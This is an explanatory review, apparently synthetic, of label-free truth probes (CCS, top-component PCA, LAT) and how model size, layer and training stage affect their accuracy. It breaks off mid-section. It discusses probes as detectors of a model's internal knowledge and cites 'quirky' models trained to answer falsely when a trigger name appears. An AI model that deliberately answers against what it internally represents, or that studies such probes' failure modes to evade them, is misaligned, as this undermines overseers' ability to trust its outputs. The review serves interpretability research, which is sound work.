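# How model size, layer and training stage affect unsupervised truth probes

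## What is a label-free truth probe, and how is its success measured?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers recorded inside a language model while it processes a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers usually fit the probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. A label-free probe, which most papers call unsupervised, is fitted without those labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the methods that most later work builds on. They were concerned about relying on human labels because a model trained to imitate human writing can pick up human mistakes, and a model trained to please human raters can produce errors that the raters miss. If the model's internal state still separates true from false in such cases, a probe fitted without labels might recover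 the difference.

How well a label-free truth probe works could depend on the model's size, the layer the probe is applied to, and how far the model's training has gone.

### Inside the model

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its contents after a given layer are the activations at that layer. Most truth probes use a single vector from the stream, often the one at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that vector has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe on it has 3,584 weights.

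Models have different numbers of layers, so relative depth is better than layer number for comparing them. Relative depth is the layer's position divided by the number of layers. For example, layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that are learned in training and then stay fixed, unlike activations, which change with every text the model reads. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) use only base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models have been through pretraining alone, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers train most base models further on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards until they answer requests. The further-trained models are called instruction-tuned models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through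 training.

### Contrast pairs and contrast-consistent search

One way to make a contrast pair is to write a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The person making the pair needs to know that exactly one version is true, but not which one. A statement and its negation work equally well, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of this kind.

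The two versions differ in their last word as well as in truth, and the difference in wording can easily hide the difference in truth. Suppose that along some direction in activation space the "Yes" version of the cat question has the value 6 and the "No" version 0. For a second question, "Is 22+59=237?", the values are 4 and 2. "Yes" has the higher value both times, although it is the right answer only to the first question. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". The means here are 5 and 1. After subtraction, the cat question has +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and the arithmetic question has −1 for "Yes" and +1 for "No", so the correct answer now has the positive value in both cases. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they found less important.

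Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then fits a linear probe to the normalised activations. The probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which one reads as the probability that the version is true. Write $p^+$ for the probability of the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for that of the "No" version. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to make the sum of two losses small, averaged over all pairs:

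$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2$$

Suppose a partly trained probe gives the cat question $p^+ = 0.8$ and $p^- = 0.3$. These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is (0.8 − (1 − 0.3))² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would be useless. Its consistency loss would be 0, but its confidence loss would be 0.25, so training moves the probe away from this solution. To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which here gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75.

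The confidence loss was meant to block the 0.5 solution, but its effect on accuracy goes beyond that. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well, reading layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60 and 70 per cent, and versions that also blocked the 0.5 solution by other means still scored only between 58 and 77 per cent. Their explanation is that extreme probabilities are easiest to reach along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence loss pulls the probe towards those directions. A good part of CCS's success therefore seems to come from truth happening to be a high-variance feature of the data, rather than from the search for logical consistency.

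When the data are less clean, the result can also depend on the random weights from which each run starts. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Schouten and Bloem's probes scored between 49 and 90 per cent over 30 starts on the same activations. Burns and colleagues run the fit ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which can be identified without labels.

However, a probe can satisfy both losses by tracking any property that holds for exactly one member of each pair, whether or not that property is truth. For example, if every prompt quotes someone's opinion, exactly one of the "Yes" and "No" versions agrees with that opinion, so the probe could track agreement instead of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) made this objection in general form in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and showed that, in practice, label-free methods detect prominent features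 other than knowledge.

### Readers based on principal components

The top-component method, called CRC-TPC in the paper by Burns and colleagues, drops the losses. For each pair, it subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. In the example above, the difference is +2 for the cat question and −2 for the sum. Whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the question, cancels in the subtraction. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the differences vary most, called the top principal component. If truth is the main thing left in the differences, this component is a truth direction. The method classifies each pair by whether its difference falls above or below zero along this direction.

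Burns and colleagues acknowledge that variance is not intrinsic to what a network computes. Stretching a direction at one layer and shrinking it again at the next can change the top component without changing the model's behaviour. Comparisons of variance between two models, or between two layers of one model, have the same problem. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) includes a later variant called VINC in its software package. VINC adds two criteria to high variance: the scores of the two versions should be negatively correlated, and they should stay stable when the question is paraphrased.

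*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a related method, linear artificial tomography (LAT). It uses a set of prompts that name the concept, for instance by asking the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in an answer, and that end just before the model would reply. LAT records the activation at the last token of each prompt, groups the prompts into pairs, subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, normalises the differences and takes their top principal component as its "reading vector". A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with that vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs usually suffice. The pairs can be random, so unlike the contrast pairs of CCS, their two members may concern different questions and may even both be true. Zou and colleagues report that with few pairs and thousands of dimensions, an occasional run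 finds a superficial feature instead of the concept and scores well below the average.

On one DeBERTa model and six datasets, LAT averaged 82 per cent and CCS averaged 69. The CCS figures come from Burns and colleagues, who used different prompts and read a different token, so we can't attribute the 13-point gap to the method. Since two label-free readings of the same model can differ this much, comparisons between model sizes also mean little unless the method, prompt and token stay the same.

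### Which side is true?

None of these methods determines which side of its direction means "true". The probe sorts pairs into two groups, and someone still has to label them. For example, if the "Yes" version of a pair is true, a CCS probe has a loss of 0.0025 whether it assigns probabilities of 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "No" or the reverse. Principal components have the same ambiguity, because a direction and its opposite capture the same variance.

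Burns and colleagues score both ways of naming the two groups against the correct answers and report the better score. They also describe a way to name the groups without the answers. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, their conjunction must be false, so the group containing the conjunction is the false one. This relies on the model handling conjunctions well, and they offer it as a possibility in principle. Most later work uses a few labels to decide which group is true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, flip a probe that ranks labelled validation examples worse than chance, and LAT also takes its sign from labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still reports CCS results for the better of the two directions and the best layer.

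Using labels only to decide which of a probe's two outputs means "true" is mostly harmless, but it raises the baseline. Accuracy under the better of the two namings cannot fall below 50 per cent, and pure guessing would average about 52 per cent on a test set of 400 questions. Random directions can score much higher than random guesses because they may happen to correlate with truth. Mallen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Fabien Roger that some probes with random weights reach high scores once labels have fixed their sign, so they compare their own probes with ten million random ones. Picking the layer with the best test score biases results further upward, probably more so for large models, which tend to have more layers to pick from.

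### The supervised ceiling and the recovered share

A label-free accuracy of 70 per cent is hard to interpret by itself. The natural comparison is a linear probe fitted with the correct answers on the same activations, and its accuracy is the supervised ceiling. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues obtained 71.2 per cent with CCS and 83.7 with logistic regression, the standard labelled probe. The recovered share expresses the first as a fraction of the second, with both counted from chance:

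$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{label-free accuracy} - 50}{\text{supervised ceiling} - 50}$$

For those averages it comes to 21.2/33.7, or 63 per cent. The share can fall while label-free accuracy rises, as these invented figures show:

| | Label-free accuracy | Supervised ceiling | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 70% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Large model | 68% | 95% | 18/45 = 40% |

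The larger model's label-free probe scores eight points higher than the smaller model's, but it falls 27 points short of a labelled probe, compared with 10 points for the smaller model. Somebody who wants a working lie detector will care about the eight-point gain, but the gap between label-free and labelled probes matters more for judging whether truth has become easier to find.

Mallen and colleagues used a similar measure to the recovered share, "performance gap recovered", with a weak probe's score in place of chance. Their results show that the measure is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. On a dataset about authors, both round to 0.64, so the denominator is close to zero and the figure for CCS is −14.59. A recovered share deserves no more trust when a model's ceiling is 54 per cent, because that is close to chance.

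The labelled probe may also underestimate the ceiling. Burns and colleagues fit theirs on at most 600 questions per dataset, and more data could well improve its accuracy. Wu and Wei find that labelled probes level off after fewer labels on larger models. A probe fitted on a few hundred labels may therefore underestimate the ceiling more in a small model than in a large one, which would inflate the small model's recovered share.

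Some papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher truth score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and Wei use probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, because gains near the top look small in AUROC even when they are large reductions in error (a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error). AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a probe with a badly placed cut-off between "true" and "false" can have a high AUROC and an accuracy near 50%. Converting one figure into the other requires the scores themselves. Wu and Wei's probes all use labels, so their errors describe the ceiling but not the share of it that label-free probes recover.

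### Knowing, encoding and salience

Papers on this subject conflate three quantities. The first is the model's knowledge, which Farquhar and colleagues use as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in its parameters. The second is how linearly the model's activations encode the truth of the statement it is processing, which the supervised ceiling estimates. The third is salience, meaning how much the truth feature varies compared with everything else in the activations. Label-free methods depend on all three.

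A model may know whether a statement is true without encoding that in its activations. Burns and colleagues note that the model must be able to evaluate the statement and must also actually do so while reading, and that it is unclear when this happens. The model's output does not reliably show whether its activations encode the truth. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe fitted to final-layer activations with the correct labels still reached an AUROC of 0.862 on prompts containing "Bob", compared with 0.867 on those where the models had learned to answer correctly.

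A model can encode truth cleanly without making it salient. Schouten and Bloem applied the top-component method to statements about which country a city lies in, again at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The method scored 99 per cent at the token that carries the answer, but only 51 per cent at the full stop right after it. Truth was still encoded at the full stop, where the second component scored 97 per cent. On a dataset of numerical comparisons, the top component at the full stop scored 56 per cent and the fourth scored 94. Knowing to pick the second or fourth component would have required labels. CCS found good probes on the same full-stop activations (medians of 98 and 92 per cent), so the failure of one label-free method is weak evidence that all of them would fail.

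Size, layer and training stage need not change these quantities together. A larger model can store more facts, which should raise the highest achievable score on any test that includes obscure ones. It can also represent more of everything else, such as tone, topic and who is speaking, so whether truth becomes more or less prominent has to be tested. Moving the probe to another layer doesn't change the model's parameters, so differences in accuracy between layers reflect how far the computation has progressed and what else is in the residual stream, not what the model knows. Pretraining plausibly changes all three, since the model learns facts and ways of representing them at the same time. Instruction tuning may add few facts but reorganise the activations around giving correct answers, in which case a label-free probe would improve a great deal even though the model knows hardly more than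 before.

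## Are label-free probes more accurate on larger models?

Label-free probes are usually more accurate on larger models, though the models compared rarely differ only in size. Studies that report accuracy by size generally find higher accuracy on the largest models than on the smallest. At sizes in between, a larger model sometimes scores lower than a smaller one, and on one model with 30 billion parameters CCS did little better than guessing. The two comparisons that cover the most models use "truth" loosely. One tests whether probes can separate harmful statements from safe ones, and the other tests whether they can predict which of two texts people prefer.

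### LAT on the LLaMA-2 models

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) provides the cleanest comparison. It applied LAT, which takes a top principal component from prompts that name the concept, to Meta's base LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The tests used five multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, everyday common sense and reading comprehension. Each run extracted a direction from 3 to 25 example questions without using the answers, and used labels only to pick the layer and the sign. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, and the two rows of means are simple averages of the published scores.

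| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 54.7 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.6 | 68.3 | 75.1 |
| ARC, easy questions | 80.3 | 86.3 | 92.6 |
| ARC, hard questions | 53.2 | 64.1 | 79.9 |
| RACE | 45.9 | 62.9 | 72.1 |
| Mean for LAT | 59.3 | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| Mean for few-shot prompting | 56.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 |

LAT's accuracy rose on all five benchmarks from 7 to 13 billion parameters and again from 13 to 70 billion, but the gains shrank relative to the increase in model size. The first step, slightly less than a doubling, added 9 points on average, while the second, a more than fivefold increase, added 8.

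These numbers don't show whether truth became easier to find in larger models or whether those models just encoded more correct answers. Zou and colleagues did not fit a labelled probe on the same activations, so there is no supervised ceiling to compare with. The recovered share defined here would not work either, because it counts from 50 per cent and guessing would score only 20 to 25 per cent on these tests. The nearest substitute is few-shot prompting, where the model is given a few solved questions and then answers a new one. LAT's average lead over prompting grew from 2.8 points on the smallest model to 8.7 on the largest, but much of that growth comes from RACE, where prompting did badly at every size. Without RACE the lead grew from 3.6 points to 6.0, and on CommonsenseQA prompting beat LAT by 3.4 points on the 70-billion model. The growing lead is therefore only limited evidence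 that the internal signal improves faster than the model's answers.

Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used the chat versions of the three models and extracted the direction from three different sets of examples. With examples from the ARC science questions, accuracy fell from 55.0 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model to 49.6 on the 13-billion model, then rose to 65.9 on the 70-billion model. The 13-billion model scored between 4.0 and 5.8 points below the 7-billion model with all three sets. The 70-billion model scored about 11 points above the 7-billion model.

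Part of the dip comes from how Zou and colleagues chose the layer. They used a handful of labelled validation examples, which seems to have worked poorly for the 13-billion-parameter model. When they reported the layer that scored best on the test set, that model gained between 2.9 and 10.0 points, while neither of the other two gained more than 3.3. It then overtook the 7-billion model with one of the three example sets, although scores with that set varied a lot between trials (a standard deviation of 5.6 points). Accuracy can therefore rise and fall across model sizes because the layer was chosen well for one model and badly for another, even if the models encode truth equally well.

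Zou and colleagues concluded that larger models have better internal models of truth. Their strongest support for this comes from the models' verbal ratings rather than from LAT. When they asked each chat model to describe in words how truthful an answer was, accuracy rose from 32.2 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model to 50.3 on the 13-billion and 59.2 on the largest. LAT was at least 22 points more accurate than these ratings on the smallest model, about level on the 13-billion, and 7 to 11 points ahead on the largest. The activations of the smallest model evidently held a good deal of usable information that was missing from its ratings. The larger models were better at putting such information into words, which is different from holding it in a form that a label-free probe can read.

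### Probes on preference judgements

By far the widest range of model sizes comes from *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as judges of text. It tested 15 instruction-tuned models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters.

The probe is the top-component method with a different name. For example, a prompt contains two summaries and ends with a sentence that names either Choice 1 or Choice 2 as more coherent. The two possible endings form the contrast pair. Maiya and colleagues read the last-layer activation at the final token. Three of their datasets contain human ratings of text quality. The other three test common sense with questions that have a definite answer, such as which of two endings fits a story.

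Maiya and colleagues compared a label-free probe with prompting the same model for its choice, running each prompt twice with the order of the options swapped. The probe agreed better with the human labels than prompting did on 14 of the 15 models. The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest. The method may need a minimum model size, but a single exception is weak evidence for a threshold. More surprisingly, the probe on a small model nearly always beat prompting on a much larger model from the same family, so a usable signal is present well before the largest sizes. The study compared sizes only within families because performance changed with scale differently in different families, and a curve drawn through all 15 models would have mixed the effects of size and family.

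The human labels may also hide some of the benefit of model size. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, label-free and labelled probes both reached an F1 score of roughly 0.8. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The human raters agreed with each other only 80 per cent of the time, so a better model would have little room to score higher. Scores can be much higher where the answer is less a matter of taste. On Llama 3.1 70B, label-free probes fitted on other datasets still reached 0.98 or 0.99 on the story endings, but only 0.70 to 0.77 on the three text-quality datasets.

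On the six main datasets, labelled probes fitted on 5,000 examples always did better than label-free ones, by a larger margin for text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues think this is because quality ratings are subjective, so a probe trained on labels learns what these particular raters like. If so, the labelled probes' accuracy, which serves as the upper bound in such a study, reflects agreement with the raters as much as what the model encodes.

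One part of this study is more directly relevant to salience. Maiya and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe at every layer of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, again on MT-Bench. The labelled probes improved smoothly and levelled off 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the layers. The label-free probes stayed at an F1 of about 0.5 and then jumped to about 0.8, and within a family the jump came earlier in larger models. Model size affected where the label-free probes began to work much more than it affected their best score. Maiya and colleagues suggest that when a model has more capacity, the judgement becomes the most prominent difference within each pair at an earlier layer. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern well.

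It is less clear whether the models use the directions these probes find. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations at all layers, the models' own judgements hardly changed (F1 moved by at most 0.03). They suggest that many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions may classify equally well. They also suggest that the probe may detect how a model processes an answer already in the text, rather than how it chooses one.

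### Harmful and safe statements

A variant of CCS shows the most striking difference between small and large models. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal studied 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements with safe ones. For example, one pair matches a claim that women are too emotional to lead with a claim that women lead effectively in many fields. Some pairs differ only by the word "not". Each statement appears with both "Yes" and "No", so an ordinary CCS probe gives four outputs per pair.

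Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h^+$ and $h^-$ for its outputs on the harmful one. Accuracy here means how well the scores separate safe statements from harmful ones. Sadiekh and colleagues add two measures of consistency:

$$\text{CI} = s^+h^+ + s^-h^-$$

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]\cdot \text{sign}(s^+ - h^+)\cdot \text{sign}(h^- - s^-)$$

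The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency (PC) is close to zero when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other, and negative when the preferred statement changes with the suffix. If the four outputs are 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, CI is 0.17 and PC is 0.001, both good values.

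Sadiekh and colleagues fitted probes at every layer and split the models at 2 billion parameters:

| | Under 2B | 2B and over |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with accuracy of at least 0.625 | 19% | 52.4% |
| Layers with accuracy of at least 0.75 | 1.6% | 28% |

The small models have 204 layers in total and the large ones 239. If each layer counts once for each of the two main datasets, about 7 of 408 probes on the small models reached 0.75, compared with about 134 of 478 on the large models.

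Size can't be credited with all of this large difference, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways. The seven large models are versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. All are decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. Of the nine small models, three are DeBERTa encoders, in which every token can draw on the words both before and after it, and three combine a BERT encoder with a BERT decoder. The other three are small decoders of the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo type, which are years older than Llama 3. Sadiekh and colleagues also read the activations at the first token in encoders but at the last in decoders. More than half of the large models have also had instruction or safety tuning, which by itself seems to raise accuracy in this test.

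Sadiekh and colleagues compared encoders with decoders and found that their median accuracies differ by only 0.009, but this doesn't rule out architecture as the explanation. The comparison covers 102 encoder layers and 102 decoder layers, which add up to the 204 layers of the small group. Few of those layers separate the statements well, so the two medians would almost certainly be close. We can't infer from this how a modern encoder with 8 billion parameters would do.

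A split into two groups also can't show the shape of a trend. The table would look the same whether accuracy climbed gradually from 110 million to 9 billion parameters or jumped somewhere between GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2 2B.

The probe could be separating the pairs by offensiveness or social acceptability rather than truth. Many of the statements are value judgements, such as whether men should show vulnerability, and these are not true or false in the way that a statement about a capital city is. Sadiekh and colleagues ruled out one simple shortcut, which is to detect the word "not". It occurs in 52.8 per cent of the harmful statements and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones in the negation dataset, so its presence barely helps to tell them apart. When they replaced "not" with a meaningless string, accuracy fell in every model that had separated the statements to begin with. This shows that the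 probes on those models respond to negation, but a feature for offensiveness would respond to it as well.

The large models also look worse on the consistency measures than on accuracy. Among large-model layers with an accuracy of at least 0.75, the median contradiction index was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that returns 0.5 for every input. So even when a probe classifies most statements correctly, its scores for a statement and its opposite are typically far from the clean pattern in the worked example.

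### Large models on which CCS did poorly

CCS performed poorly on LLaMA 30B, which suggests that model size is not the main factor in its accuracy. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested it on simple factual statements paired with their negations, and normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues had done. Their linear probes reached a very low loss of 0.002 to 0.004, but accuracy was between 53 and 56 per cent, which they judged no better than chance.

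The low loss shows that the probes had found something consistent, and Levinstein and Herrmann identified what it was for one type of probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. At the last layer and the fourth from last, these networks learned to distinguish the statement in each pair that contained the negation from the one that didn't. Subtracting the means should have hidden that difference, and it may have done so for linear probes, but the more flexible networks could still recover it.

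The poor result on LLaMA 30B may be partly due to the choice of layers, since the tests covered only layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, a relative depth of 0.87 or more. Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes, applied to the middle layer of the much smaller Llama-2-7B, did far better on simple statements. The datasets differ, so the layer can't be blamed for the whole gap, but the fourfold difference in size clearly did not determine which probes did better. Maiya and colleagues also got good results from the very last layer, so late layers can't fully explain the poor result. However, their models were instruction-tuned and they prompted for a judgement, whereas LLaMA 30B was a base model given bare sentences and may never have computed whether they were true.

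CCS may also have had less to find in this model. Levinstein and Herrmann trained labelled probes on the same model, and these classified plain statements well, but five of six such probes did worse than chance on negated versions of scientific facts and company descriptions. CCS compares a statement with its negation, so it can't use a direction that reverses its meaning when a sentence contains "not".

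CCS's weakness on autoregressive (left-to-right) models dates back to the first experiments with the method. Burns and colleagues tested only one such model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and CCS averaged 62.1 per cent accuracy on it. It reached 84.8 per cent on UnifiedQA, an encoder-decoder model trained specifically to answer questions. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) looked for the causes of this weakness. They raised CCS's accuracy on autoregressive models, replicating an earlier result by Belrose and Mallen, and also studied the effect of putting several examples in the prompt before the question (multi-shot context).

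None of these changes makes the model bigger, so if they raise accuracy on the same network, some of the original deficit came from the procedure rather than the model's size. Examples in the prompt plausibly help a base model by making it clear that the task is to judge an answer, which a larger or tuned model may recognise without them. In that case, the measured benefit of size would depend on the prompt and would shrink as prompts improved. Examples with correct answers would also reintroduce labels through the prompt, even though the probe was fitted without any.

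Bashkansky and colleagues also added an early-exit baseline, which passes the activations at an intermediate layer straight to the model's output step and reads off the answer. CCS contributes something only where it beats this baseline. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so early-exit accuracy would probably rise with size as well, and a researcher comparing model sizes without this baseline could mistake the model's better answers for a better probe.

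CCS remains sensitive to the form of the statements even at 70 billion parameters. The forum post *CCS on compound sentences* describes about 500 runs on Llama 2 70B using TruthfulQA answers, some of them joined by "and" or "or". It provisionally found that probes fitted on simple statements are unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa.

### How uneven is the trend?

Random variation alone could make accuracy look uneven across model sizes. Schouten and Bloem's CCS results on SNLI varied so much with the starting weights that a 5-point difference between two neighbouring sizes is weak evidence of a real effect unless it holds across many restarts. LAT has no random starting weights, but its results depend on which few examples it is given, and its TruthfulQA scores had standard deviations of up to 4.6 points even on layers chosen in advance.

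Other ways of testing what a model knows show a similar irregularity. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) measures the consistency of methods for detecting when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question. Consistency rose slightly with model size for a method based on token probabilities, but it stayed flat or fell for other methods, and for one it peaked at 3 billion parameters and was lower at 70 billion. A method that relies on the model's own reflection agreed with the other methods only about half the time at every size. The comparison is loose, because none of these methods is a truth probe and consistency isn't accuracy, but it suggests that a larger model doesn't automatically make every method of reading its knowledge more reliable.

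No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted the same kind of label-free probe to plain true and false statements across several sizes of a single model family. Wu and Wei test a suitable range of model sizes, but they use labelled probes. Older CCS results on LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters mainly concern whether a truth direction transfers from one topic to another. The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one could fit CCS and a labelled probe to the same contrast pairs at every layer of each model, with enough restarts to check whether a drop in accuracy is due to an unlucky initialization.

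## Does truth become one general direction as models grow?

For simple factual statements, truth partly becomes one general direction as models grow. Among the Llama models compared so far, larger ones tend to separate true from false along directions that agree better across topics and sentence forms. The agreement varies with the statements used, and a newer 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as an older 13-billion-parameter one.

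Accuracy on a single dataset doesn't show whether a model has one general truth direction. Labelled probes make fewer errors on larger models, as Wu and Wei's scaling law describes, but a probe can be almost perfect on statements about cities and useless on statements about numbers. If each kind of statement has its own truth direction, a label-free probe fitted on one kind won't work on another. If they all share one, researchers could fit the probe on easy statements and use it on hard ones.

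### The statements and where to read them

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a shared direction in the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote statements that the models would very likely get right, because they weren't trying to measure how much the models know. Each dataset follows one template. One says which country a city is in, another gives the English meaning of a Spanish word, and two compare numbers, one using "larger" ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and the other using "smaller". They also negated the city and Spanish statements by inserting "not", and made two more datasets by joining city statements with "and" or "or". For testing, they added three messier datasets from earlier work.

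The models must encode something about truth beyond the plausibility of text, because probes for plausibility did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. Marks and Tegmark fitted these probes, using labels, on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They also measured the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns. It is 0.95 for the Spanish statements, which makes the two hard to tell apart there, but −0.89 for the negated Spanish statements, because false negations are usually more probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

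To choose which token to read, Marks and Tegmark ran each model on a false statement, such as one placing Chicago in Canada. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". If a swap pushes the model towards answering "TRUE", that activation matters for the answer. The swaps that mattered were at the city name, the statement's last word, its full stop and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop. At the last word, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. But Schouten and Bloem found that the full stop was the worse choice for pair differences on the 7-billion model, so neither position is safe for every label-free method.

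### "Larger than" and "smaller than"

Marks and Tegmark plotted the models' activations for true and false statements along the top two principal components, without asking the models whether the statements were true. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separate clearly within each dataset of simple statements. The differences between model sizes are easiest to see when the two sets of number comparisons are plotted together.

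In the 7-billion-parameter model, the mixed "larger than" and "smaller than" statements cluster by wording, such as whether they contain "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separates true from false in both datasets, but in opposite directions, so the true "larger than" statements lie on the same side as the false "smaller than" ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the true statements from both datasets lie on the same side.

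Suppose someone runs PCA on a mixture of these statements, without pairing them, and uses the top component as a truth probe. The plots imply roughly these results, although nobody measured the accuracies:

| | What the top component follows | Accuracy on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Wording, such as the presence of "eighty" | About 50% |
| 13B | Probably which of the two numbers is larger | About 50%, correct on one template and reversed on the other |
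| 70B | Truth | High |

A researcher could easily misread the 13-billion-parameter model's results, because the probe would look successful on each dataset separately. If the researcher chose whichever sign scored better on each dataset, as is often done in label-free evaluations, the scores would not show the reversal.

The 7-billion-parameter model probably also represents whether these comparisons are true. In a comment on the forum post *how well do truth probes generalise*, Marks wrote that when each dataset was plotted alone, the plot looked similar to the 13-billion model's, and that only the plot of the mixed datasets looked degenerate.

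### Why the directions can point opposite ways

Marks and Tegmark attribute the opposite directions to a second feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. For the city statements, they suggest that this feature is "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so the feature is high both for the true statement that Beijing is in China and for the false statement that it isn't.

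A simplified calculation shows how the relative strength of the two features sets the angle. Let truth lie along a unit vector $u$ with strength $a$, and association along a perpendicular unit vector $w$ with strength $b$. After centring, the four kinds of statement sit at these points:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $au + bw$ | $-au - bw$ |
| Negated | $au - bw$ | $-au + bw$ |

Plain statements therefore separate along $au + bw$ and negated ones along $au - bw$. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

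$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If truth is three times as strong as association, the directions for plain and negated statements are similar, with a cosine of 0.8. If truth and association are equally strong, the directions are at right angles. If association is three times as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.8, and a probe fitted on plain statements would misclassify most negated ones.

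The 13-billion-parameter model goes through all three arrangements as it processes a statement. At layer 6 of 40, plain and negated city statements separate in opposite directions. The two directions are roughly at right angles around layers 11 and 12, and they line up by layer 15. In the calculation, truth overtakes association somewhere between relative depths of 0.15 and 0.38. But "larger than" and "smaller than" statements still separate in opposite directions at layer 15. Since the model has a shared direction for only one of these pairs of datasets, there is no single size at which truth becomes general.

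The smaller models may reach the same arrangement as the 70-billion-parameter model, but at a deeper layer. Marks and Tegmark report that their qualitative results hold from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, which counts against this. However, the city directions rotate considerably within a few layers, so I wouldn't rule it out for every pair of datasets.

The calculation also shows why contrast pairs help. Subtracting a false negation, at $-au + bw$, from the true plain statement it negates, at $au + bw$, leaves only $2au$. Association cancels however strong it is, because both statements share it. The word "eighty" would cancel in the same way if a "larger than" statement were paired with the "smaller than" statement about the same numbers. CCS and the top-component method can therefore find truth in a model where plain PCA finds something else. LAT has less protection when its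 pairs are random. Real features may interact with "not" instead of adding up, so the cancellation is unlikely to be perfect.

### Fitting probes on one topic and testing on another

Marks and Tegmark compared CCS with two kinds of labelled probe. One was logistic regression. The other, difference-in-means, uses the vector from the average false activation to the average true one:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

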